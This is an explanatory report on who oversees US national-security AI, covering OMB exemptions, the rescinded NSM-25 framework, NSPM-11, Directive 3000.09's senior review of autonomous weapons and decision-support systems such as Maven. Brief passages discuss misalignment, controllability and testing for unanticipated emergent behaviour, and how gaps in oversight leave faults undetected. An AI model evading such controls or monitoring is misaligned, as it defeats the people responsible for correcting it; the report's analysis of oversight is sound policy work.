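# Who oversees national-security AI that civilian rules exempt: inspectors general, congressional committees and Pentagon directives

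## Which rules do national-security AI systems escape, and what still applies?

The United States government controls its own use of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly through executive policy, and most of that policy exempts the systems that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use. The exempt systems range from software that sorts drone footage or translates intercepted messages to weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A fairly small group of bodies oversees them. The Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon, which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War) has its own policy and testing offices. Inspectors general (IGs) head their agencies' internal audit and investigation offices and report both to the agency head and to Congress. In Congress, the armed services and intelligence committees oversee these systems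 with help from an auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The rules these bodies can apply depend on which ones the exemption removes and what presidents have put in their place.

### The label and what it removes

The exemption depends on whether a system is a "national security system", a category Congress defined in an information-security statute, 44 U.S.C. 3552. The glossary of NIST, the federal standards agency, reproduces the wording. The category covers any information system run by an agency, or by a contractor for an agency, if its function involves intelligence activities, cryptologic work related to national security, command and control of military forces, or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. It also covers systems critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions, except those for routine business such as payroll, finance, logistics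 and personnel management, and systems that agencies protect at all times under the procedures for classified information.

The category therefore includes a commercial language model that a company supplies for a classified network, but not ordinary payroll software at the Pentagon. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

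The main rule for civilian federal AI comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises how agencies spend and operate. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a memorandum by OMB director Russell Vought (2025), sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The memorandum excludes AI "being used as a component of a National Security System".

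A hypothetical case shows the effect of that sentence. Suppose a civilian police force, such as the one that patrols national parks, wants cameras that compare the faces in a crowd with a watch list. Vought's memorandum presumes that this kind of biometric identification in public places is high-impact, so the agency must test the system under conditions that reflect real use before switching the cameras on. It must also write an impact assessment that covers the data, the costs and the likely effects on privacy and civil rights, have it reviewed by someone who took no part in the development, and get an official to accept the risk in writing. Once the cameras are running, the agency must monitor them, train the operators, take feedback from the public where appropriate, and offer affected people a human review and a chance to appeal. If it cannot meet these requirements, it must stop using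 the AI. The agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement but must inform OMB within 30 days, and the agency must generally publish a summary of the waiver and its justification. The agency must also list the system in a yearly inventory, which has a public version.

If an intelligence agency runs the same software in a system for following foreign agents, none of these duties apply, even if the cameras and the faces are also the same. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) leaves such uses out of the inventory, so the public cannot learn from it that the system exists. The companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, has the same exemption, according to the law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

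Vought's memorandum also exempts some agencies from certain rules, regardless of the system. Intelligence Community agencies, such as the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), do not have to follow the minimum practices for high-impact AI even outside national security systems, though the memorandum encourages them to. The Pentagon does not have to inventory its individual uses of AI. If it uses an AI tool to screen applicants for office jobs, the tool must meet the minimum practices, but the Pentagon does not have to list it publicly.

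Each agency keeps its own inventory of national security systems, and the line between these and other systems is not always clear. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), a cybersecurity order dated 12 June, called for a working group to distinguish civilian agencies' national security systems from their other systems.

The European Union's AI Act contains a comparable exclusion for AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes.

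### The rules that President Biden wrote for exempt systems

A footnote in M-25-21 refers agencies to other policies for the systems the memorandum leaves out, such as the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy, the AI ethics principles of the Director of National Intelligence, and Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The footnote omits the most detailed document then in force, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which set rules for AI in national security systems. The framework accompanied National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden signed in October 2024. Its drafters intended every federal use of AI to fall under either OMB's memorandum or the framework.

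The framework prohibited nine kinds of use. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone, or to remove humans from steps critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. Some prohibitions allowed a use under certain conditions. For instance, AI could estimate civilian casualties before a strike if the system had gone through rigorous testing and trained personnel remained responsible for the estimate.

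A longer list described high-impact uses, which agencies could pursue with safeguards. The crowd-scanning system would have been on it, because the list included identifying people in real time, solely from biometrics, for military or law enforcement action. The list also included labelling someone a suspected terrorist when that could affect their liberty, and certain malicious software that rewrites its own code without human oversight.

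The framework prescribed twelve minimum practices for these uses. An agency had to write a risk and impact assessment, and to drop the AI if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. It had to test the system in a realistic setting and, where practicable, have people outside the development team evaluate it. It also had to train staff on the system's limits and expected failures, take measures to keep them from relying on it too heavily, and give operators a protected channel for reporting unsafe or anomalous uses. After deployment, the agency had to keep monitoring the system and have people review it periodically.

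A chief AI officer could waive any of the practices for up to a year at a time, and could renew the waiver. One permitted ground was that compliance would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", which an official could interpret very broadly. To compensate, the framework required the officer to report each waiver within three days to the department head and the president's national security adviser. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had to publish the total number of waivers every year. Privacy and civil liberties officers had to describe every waiver in the annual reports they make to committees of Congress under a 2007 law.

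The framework had other weaknesses. The inventory of high-impact uses went to the national security adviser but not to Congress or the public, and autonomous weapons stayed under Directive 3000.09. Agencies' 180-day deadline to begin the practices fell in April 2025, three months after the administration that wrote them had left office. Even so, the framework gave auditors the written standard they need to judge what an agency did. They can easily establish that a risk assessment is missing or a waiver has expired.

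### NSPM-11

President Trump replaced these rules on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", a phrase that takes the framework with it. The new policy has four pillars:

- Adoption: agencies are to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced AI models broadly available to national-security staff "without delay".
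- Adaptation: agencies are to adapt commercial and open-source products from a range of suppliers, and may customise or build their own where security or the mission rules those out.
- Assurance: systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, agencies must test them, and vendors must not be able to disable or materially change them without the government's knowledge and approval.
- Accountability: agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and commanders, directors and agency heads answer for compliance at every level of command.

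The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct it when necessary. Steerability means that people can shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues the objectives they set. Both matter for misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend. Steerability helps prevent misalignment, and controllability determines whether people can notice and correct it if steering fails. NSPM-11 sets no threshold for either quality. It left the detail to standard test methods, which the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit within 120 days. It also defines "AI incident response", which includes detecting and analyzing malfunctions and attacks, but no operative provision uses the term.

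Reports under NSPM-11 go up through the executive branch. An agency head who grants a waiver to keep a company whose conduct has repeatedly conflicted with the policy must report it to the presidential assistants for science and technology and for national security. A joint strategy on AI risk goes to both assistants, the OMB director and the National Cyber Director. The test methods go to the science assistant and the National Cyber Director. The text does not name Congress or the inspectors general. They keep their legal powers, since a presidential memorandum cannot repeal a statute, but they now have to ask for information, some of which they would have received through the framework's waiver reports.

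The White House justified the change by arguing that earlier administrations had slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and had let agencies become dependent on single vendors. It added in a fact sheet that NSM-25 "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". Four days after the signing, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum mentions constitutional rights but gives agencies very little guidance on protecting them, and that nothing in it replaces the old framework. EPIC also criticised the references to the privacy of "American citizens", because the Constitution and privacy law also protect noncitizens in the United States.

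Jack Shanahan, the founder of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that the memorandum was not a dramatic break and rightly emphasized testing and control. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the Biden-era policies, also saw more continuity than change. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, went further and read the demand for rigorous testing as a sign of new caution. That reading is fair when the memorandum is compared with the administration's own 2025 orders, but much weaker when it is compared with the framework, which already required agencies to test high-impact systems in realistic conditions and stop using them if they failed.

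The two policies are alike mainly in principle, since both presidents wanted tested systems and humans responsible for them. But an inspector general checking an agency's compliance had twelve stated practices to use under the old policy and has only four broad aims under the new one. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) argues that the civil-liberties limits are also hard to enforce because, although they are clear, they have no dedicated oversight mechanism or reporting requirement, which leaves the burden entirely on commanders and agency heads.

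Whether that is enough depends on who the commanders and agency heads are. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz thought it made sense to place accountability in the chain of command. But Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, wanted Congress to write the main safeguards into law so that the executive branch does not set the limits of surveillance alone. Horowitz warned that human accountability works only if those who enforce it respect institutional checks, and he doubted that many people trust this White House to do so.

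Much now depends on a governance policy that NSPM-11 ordered for AI in these systems. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security standards, and the OMB director had 90 days, until about 3 September 2026, to issue it. The policy was to include reporting requirements and follow M-25-21 as closely as appropriate. A classified annex to NSPM-11 was due on the same date.

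As of early December 2026, no public version of either document has appeared. Officials may still have met the deadline. A classified annex is secret by design, and the Biden White House also attached one to NSM-25. The governance policy could be in force but hidden from outsiders, because under White House order NSPM-12 the committee keeps its guidance on a portal for the owners and operators of national security systems. If the committee has copied the civilian practices, the intelligence agency's crowd-scanning system again needs an impact assessment and an independent reviewer, but outsiders cannot tell whether those requirements apply.

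### The checks that remain

The other checks rest on statutes, the Constitution or the Pentagon's own policies, so they did not end with NSM-25. However, NSPM-11 ordered a rewrite of one of them, Directive 3000.09. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about how a hurried revision might affect testing and human judgement.

| Who acts | Under what authority | Before or after deployment |
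|---|---|---|
| Commanders and agency heads | NSPM-11 | Both |
| Top Pentagon officials, through the senior review of certain autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Before development and again before fielding |
| The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), home of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division | Pentagon policy on responsible AI | Mostly before |
| The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who independently judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions | 10 U.S.C. 139 | Mostly before full production |
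| Inspectors general | Inspector General Act of 1978; separate statutes for the CIA and the Intelligence Community | Mostly after |
| Armed services and intelligence committees | Congress's constitutional powers over legislation and money; National Security Act of 1947 | Both, including through the yearly defence policy law |
| GAO | Title 31 of the U.S. Code | Both, more often after |

Only executive-branch officials routinely examine a particular system before anyone uses it. If Congress knows the system exists, it can also act early by withholding money or writing a condition into law.

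Four tests show how far each body's oversight goes beyond authority on paper. The first is access, meaning whether the body can obtain the classified records, test results, system logs and witnesses it needs. The second is technical capacity, because an inspector with every clearance might read the whole file on the crowd-scanning system and still not see that its makers measured the error rate on the wrong sort of faces. The third is the power to force a change, which ranges from stopping a programme or cutting its budget to making a recommendation that the agency may ignore. The fourth is the body's record, meaning the problems it has caught and what happened afterwards. The record is the best evidence of the four but also the hardest to read, since a success inside a secret programme may stay secret.

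Oversight also depends on what prompts a body to examine a system. In a 1984 article called *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrols" from "fire alarms". In a police patrol, Congress looks for problems by examining a sample of an agency's activities through hearings, studies or field visits, whether or not anyone has complained. In a fire alarm system, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups spot violations and take them to the agency, the courts or Congress. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators who seem to neglect oversight have often just preferred fire alarms, and that this preference is sensible. Other people do most of the monitoring, and their complaints concern things voters care about, which a patrol can easily miss because it covers only a sample.

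That argument assumes that the people harmed can find out what happened to them. The civilian rules help them do so through public inventories, appeals and feedback channels. A visitor wrongly matched by the park police cameras can look up the system, ask for a human review and write to a senator, but someone wrongly matched by a classified system may never learn that software was involved.

Operators, agency staff and contractors with clearances are best placed to report problems with secret AI. A company that does so may be risking its business, because NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with firms whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policy. Employees keep the whistleblower protections that Congress has written into law. The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* had also directed agencies to update their procedures so that anyone working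 with these systems could take concerns about AI to an oversight official. That instruction lapsed with the rest of the framework, so overseers have to find more of the problems through their own checks.

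## What does Directive 3000.09 require before an autonomous weapon is fielded?

Directive 3000.09 adds approvals by top Pentagon officials to the ordinary process of developing and buying weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved a longer version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January 2023. According to Garamone's official news item, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the core stayed the same, and the update was due to changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment. NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the 2023 version.

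The directive's stated purpose is to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to target. Many of its requirements apply to every weapon with autonomous functions, including guided missiles, but far fewer weapons need the senior review.

### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role, not by how sophisticated their software is. By its definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects and engages targets by itself, but its operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

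A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, determine when to fire and steer itself through the final approach. "Fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target only after launch still count as semi-autonomous if the tactics for using them make it likely that the seeker, when it switches on, will detect only the targets the operator chose.

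A specific target group is a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class does not qualify, so an operator who sends a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model has not selected a target in the directive's sense. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a harder hypothetical case, in which an operator launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to the original group, the directive does not settle whether the operator or the software has selected them.

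Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets alone, but semi-autonomous if its makers *intend* it to engage only what an operator has selected, so some weapons fit both definitions. The Altius 600 and 700 drones made by Anduril, a defence company, can carry out an entire mission by themselves, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive that Just Security cites, the operator must still decide whether to attack. The directive partly addresses this overlap by requiring senior review for weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. It also requires operational commanders to get approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. But the text does not clearly require review of a weapon that is technically able to attack alone if its developer lists no autonomous mode.

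### Judgement without a human in the loop

The directive requires every weapon it covers to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that called the word flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. The primer adds that human judgement means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. Under that reading, a commander may have exercised enough judgement by studying an area, concluding that the only vehicles in it belong to the enemy, and launching a weapon that chooses among them, although nobody approved the particular strike.

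Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", the usual phrase for a person who approves each target. Before the 2023 revision, the Washington think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the revision did not add it.

The directive does not require a human operator in the loop, though officials sometimes describe it as if it did. In June 2026 an unnamed defence official told the news site NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may be true of current practice, but the Pentagon could change the practice without amending the directive. Just Security suggests that a natural reading of the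 directive is that the military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but the text supports only the narrower conclusion that such a weapon needs approval first.

The case for a flexible standard is reasonable. The crew of a ship under missile attack may have seconds to respond, while the planners of a strike on a building may have days, and a single rule would suit one of them badly. But a flexible standard leaves the reviewing officials with no threshold to apply and makes it hard for anyone else to show that a design fell short.

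### One weapon, from design to the battlefield

Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. A soldier marks a square on a map, ten kilometres on each side, sets a 40-minute limit and launches. The munition searches the square for mobile air-defence launchers, identifies one with its own image-recognition software and dives into it. Nobody confirms the target, because the Army expects the enemy to jam the radio link. A similar weapon, Israel's Harpy, dates from the early 1990s. It hunts for enemy radar transmitters and was arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, as Just Security notes.

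The Army first has to work out which category the munition falls into. The munition is autonomous because it selects its own targets, and no exemption applies because it attacks instead of defending. If the Army is unsure, it can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the 2023 directive created. The group includes staff from the Pentagon's policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. It advises on whether a weapon needs senior review and on problems that might come up in that review.

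Directive 3000.09 requires that an autonomous munition be designed to complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. A jammed munition cannot receive that input, so it must be designed to break off. The controls must show a trained soldier the system's status and which actions the soldier and the munition each perform, and must provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also calls for technology and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain, which is hard to do with image-recognition software.

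Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which the glossary defines as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. They do not have to reach the lowest possible risk, since a weapon could achieve that by never firing. The directive puts no number on "acceptable", but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the work of setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

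**Legal review.** Military lawyers examine whether the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. They conduct a preliminary review before formal development and a full one before fielding. For the munition, an obvious question is whether it can distinguish a launcher from a civilian lorry where the Army plans to use it.

The Army must then submit the munition for senior review before formal development begins. The reviewers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Formal development begins at "Milestone B", a set decision point in the acquisition process, for major programmes and after the preliminary design review for smaller ones. The Army may therefore have experimented with prototypes for some time before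 this review, but it has not yet settled the final design.

At this point the officials can judge only designs and plans. They would check whether the munition's logic for picking a target accounts for the risk to everything else in the square, such as a crane lorry whose outline resembles a launcher. They would also check that the Army has a credible testing plan.

After approval, the Army develops the munition and tests it in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. A good test would include decoys, camouflage and launchers parked next to buses. The directive also requires "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior" but does not prescribe a method. This is the closest it comes to requiring a check on whether an AI system might pursue something its makers did not intend. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogramme the software with new data to correct faults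 that appear in use.

These duties apply however the Army buys the munition and whether or not the Pentagon's central testers oversee it, but the independence of the testing depends more on the programme. The research under secretary oversees developmental tests. DOT&E approves operational test plans and evaluates the results for major programmes and others designated for its oversight. A cheap munition may fall into neither group, in which case the Army largely judges its own weapon until the senior officials see the results.

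Senior officials must review the weapon before it is fielded, meaning made available for operational use rather than for tests, exercises or experiments. For this review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and the other two officials remain. The three must verify that the Army has done what it earlier planned to do.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
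|---|---|---|
| Approving officials | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Controls, doctrine and training have demonstrably allowed for it |
| Limits and bystanders | The design keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and its targeting logic accounts for risks to non-targets | No separate item; falls under testing and lawful use |
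| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogramme the system quickly |
| Safety and security | The design minimises failures and their consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate; controls are understandable and include clear steps for deactivation |
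| AI principles | Plans exist for following the Pentagon's AI ethics principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review is complete | Full legal review is complete |

All three officials must approve at each stage. If any of them does not, the directive's flow chart ends with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system."

If the Army wants to update the recognition software a year after fielding the weapon, it must test whether the update has degraded any critical safety feature and look for new "operating states", meaning conditions the system could not be in before. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can require additional tests of each new state, and some changes may require a new operational test of the entire system. The Congressional Research Service reads these rules as covering changes made through machine learning, so a munition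 that learned from its missions would have to be tested again.

A new version needs another senior review only if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. An update that lets the software recognise a second model of launcher might well be covered, but one that lets it target pickup trucks in a city would almost certainly need a new review. Much depends on how broadly the officials worded the original approval.

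### Weapons that skip the senior review

The directive exempts four classes from senior review, though not from its design, testing and legal requirements:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment ("materiel") as targets;
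- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

The exemption for the defence of drones was new in 2023. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had exempted only the defence of crewed platforms and installations.

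The Army's munition could join the first class if its designers required a soldier to select each target. It would search the same square with the same software, but when it found a launcher, it would send back a picture and wait. It would attack only if the soldier marked the launcher, so if the link failed before then, it would not attack. Adding an abort button instead would not be enough. The button would make the munition operator-supervised, but supervised weapons are exempt only if they are defensive, and this one seeks out targets.

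The system is now a semi-autonomous weapon, even though its airframe, warhead and recognition software are the same. The Army still has to test it, train its operators and complete the legal review. The directive also calls for the decision that the exemption applies to be recorded in writing before formal development and again before fielding. But the two under secretaries and the vice chairman no longer have to approve the weapon at either stage.

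That is sensible if the soldier really judges each picture. If the picture is blurred and the soldier has five seconds, the approval may add little to the software's decision, and a flaw in the software will have much the same effect as it would without the approval. The directive addresses this risk through its rules on controls and training, which the Army applies without senior review.

The radio link also matters more in the new design. The 2012 directive stated that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not start selecting their own targets when communications fail. The 2023 text drops that sentence, so a programme office no longer has a specific design rule to check against, though the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still implies the same limit. If the Army later restored the option to attack without confirmation, perhaps through a software update, the munition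 would need both senior reviews.

The directive does not cover decision-support systems that recommend targets but are not themselves weapons, no matter how strongly they influence what a soldier decides to hit.

For weapons that need the senior officials' review, the deputy secretary of defense can waive it "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may request a waiver. The directive does not define urgency, set a time limit or require a waived weapon to go through the review later. Under the 2012 version, a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the military services to carry out legal reviews. The waiver clause does not cover that paragraph or the general rules on design and testing, so a waived weapon should still have to undergo testing and legal review.

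### What the public record shows

Very little is public about how the Pentagon has used this process. A 2019 Congressional Research Service report, quoted by Human Rights Watch (2023), found that "no weapon system is known to have gone through" the senior review, which was then seven years old. When campaigners asked about this at a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. The defence technology news site DefenseScoop (2023) asked for months that year whether the department had approved any autonomous system under the revised directive, but officials repeatedly declined to share information. In June 2026, the site's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons the process had covered.

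The public does not know how many weapons have entered the review, or how often officials have approved a weapon, refused one or waived the review. Congress now requires annual reports on approvals and deployments, and notice of each waiver, so some committee members should know more than the public.

The lack of known cases has several possible explanations. Perhaps nobody proposed a weapon that needed the review, because the technology was not ready or commanders did not want it. Developers may have kept a person selecting targets to stay exempt, in which case the directive restrained autonomy without anyone filing a request. The officials may also have reviewed several weapons in secret and turned some down. Or programmes may have wrongly classified their weapons as semi-autonomous.

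People who know the process tend to think well of it. CSIS called the 2012 version of the senior review "incredibly rigorous". Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the flow chart and the working group had turned a vague process into one that officials could follow, without placing major new limits on autonomous weapons. The review could also discipline designers early. A team that knows three senior officials will ask how its munition stays inside its assigned area has a good reason to solve that problem while the design is still easy to change. Soldiers also have an obvious interest in weapons that will not endanger them, and Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys.

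This account of incentives is plausible, but there is little public evidence of results. None of these sources identifies a weapon that the review changed or stopped. The review may also have less influence on the early design of commercial products. The directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the Pentagon develops and then fields. This seems to imply that a finished munition bought from a company needs only the second review, which happens after the company has made the main design choices.

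Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, considers the directive an inadequate response to the weapons' ethical, legal and security risks. Separately, it argues that people outside the Pentagon cannot monitor the policy or hold anyone to it without more transparency, and that the department should clarify who decides whether a weapon needs the review.

The officials who run the process all work for the department that wants the weapons. Every member of the working group must be a federal employee or a serving member of the military, and the inspector general has no seat. The CDAO, one of the group's more independent members on AI, is also now closer to the officials it advises. According to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*, the CDAO used to report directly to the deputy secretary, but since August 2025 it has reported to the research under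 secretary, one of the three approving officials at the first review.

The senior review has more access and power than any outside check. The three officials can see classified test results, and any one of them can stop a weapon before it is built. But outsiders cannot tell a review that refuses every unsafe design from one that approves everything, so the process is not a proven safeguard, though the officials quite possibly use their power well.

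Publishing the number of approvals and refusals would help, but it would leave out what is probably the most important decision, whether a weapon is exempt from senior review. The directive requires a record of that decision but doesn't name the official who makes it, and the working group advises only when a military service or agency asks. If the Army wrongly classified a munition as semi-autonomous, the senior officials might never learn that it needed their review.

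## Which military AI falls outside the directive, and how is it being rewritten?

Most of the AI the American armed forces use is not a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 does not apply to it. The 2023 version excludes unarmed vehicles and aircraft, however autonomous, as well as mines, "cyberspace capabilities" and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. These exclusions cover software that analyses intelligence, programs that recommend targets, and general-purpose language models on classified networks. A program that breaks into an enemy's air-defence computers and chooses which ones to disable is also outside the directive, though a drone that did the same job with explosives would need the senior review.

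### Where the directive stops

A hypothetical strike illustrates the boundary. An unarmed drone photographs a town. Software compares the pictures with intercepted radio traffic and older maps, classifies a warehouse as a rocket store and ranks it twelfth on a list of 200 possible targets. A language model summarizes the evidence in half a page. An officer reads the summary and approves the strike, and an aircraft fires a missile that homes in on the warehouse.

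| Step | Does Directive 3000.09 apply? |
|---|---|
| Sensor: the drone photographs the town | No, because the drone is unarmed |
| Software: programs pick out the warehouse, rank it and summarise the evidence | No, because the programs are separate from any weapon |
| Human approval: the officer authorises the strike | In part: the officer must use the missile with care and within the law of war |
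| Strike: the missile homes in on the warehouse | Yes, including testing and legal review, but not senior review, because a person selected the target |

The directive requires a weapon's controls to be easy for a trained operator to understand. But the officer in this example decides from a different screen, which shows the ranked list. The directive does not require that screen to show that the radio intercept is three months old, or how often the software mistakes ordinary warehouses for rocket stores.

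Whether the directive requires testing depends on where the software runs. If the Army builds recognition software into a missile, it must test that software in realistic conditions, even if the software only points out possible targets to an operator. If the Army runs the same software on a server that feeds targets to a hundred missiles, the directive requires no test, although a fault there could misdirect all of them.

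The directive has no explicit rule for software that sends the warehouse's coordinates straight to an armed drone, bypassing the officer. The drone alone is not autonomous under the directive, because it does not select the target. It is not semi-autonomous either, because an operator, which the glossary defines as a person, must have selected the target. Pentagon lawyers could sensibly treat the drone and the software together as one autonomous weapon. The directive's exemptions mention "networked defense", so its drafters evidently knew that a weapon's parts can be in different places.

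The Maven Smart System is the real system closest to the one in the example. It searches satellite images, drone and sensor feeds, social media and data bought from brokers for people and objects of interest. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the Pentagon has reportedly used AI in the war with Iran to generate hundreds of target recommendations, locate and rank the targets, and evaluate whether striking them is legal. Maven is one of the systems involved, and it incorporates Anthropic's language model, Claude. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recounts that in March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, made Maven a formal programme of record and in effect the central system in the Pentagon's plan to connect the services' sensors and weapons.

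Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of that war, NOTUS reported, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people work on such a campaign at once, so the figure does not prove that anyone rushed an approval, but at that pace officers have to rely heavily on what the software shows them. Early in the war, American forces also struck a girls' school by mistake after labelling it a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. It is not established that AI had any part in choosing the school. The error still shows why testing only the weapon is not enough, since a missile can work as designed and hit the wrong building if it is given the wrong target.

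Contracts can also limit the use of general-purpose models, but the Pentagon has tried to loosen those limits. It adopted a policy that AI companies must accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March 2026 after the company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

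There is a reasonable case for leaving decision-support systems out of a weapons directive. A person still makes the decision, and much of this software does what maps, databases and staff officers have always done. The law of war and the rules of engagement apply to the strike regardless of who or what suggested it. A defence official told NOTUS that operators and their commanders, not the software, must answer for whether the military uses AI lawfully. That principle settles who is to blame after a bad strike, but it does not require anyone to measure the software's error rate beforehand, as the directive's testing rules do for weapons.

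### Should the software count as a weapon?

CSIS argues that the directive should cover the software that commands weapons. The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role, but in practice people apply that test to the drone or munition that delivers the force. CSIS says the software behind the drone can merge sensor feeds, assign targets and decide when to strike, and expects it to do so soon without a human operator. It proposes defining an autonomous weapon system as any agent that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is built into a munition or is software that commands one.

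The war in Ukraine is the main evidence that the military will want such software. Drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS, and flying one small drone against a target typically takes three to six people. An army that wants to fly thousands at once has to leave much of the coordination to software.

Under the proposed definition, a system like Maven would need the senior review if it could order strikes by itself. If an officer still chose each target from its list, the software would at most be semi-autonomous. The services would then have to test it, make its displays understandable and complete a legal review, but they would not need the senior officials' approval.

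CSIS also says, more broadly, that the directive should cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to death or destruction. That could include a program that summarises intercepted messages, or one that decides which artillery battery gets the next delivery of shells. The senior officials could not review all such programs carefully, and programme offices would have a strong reason to argue that their own software was harmless.

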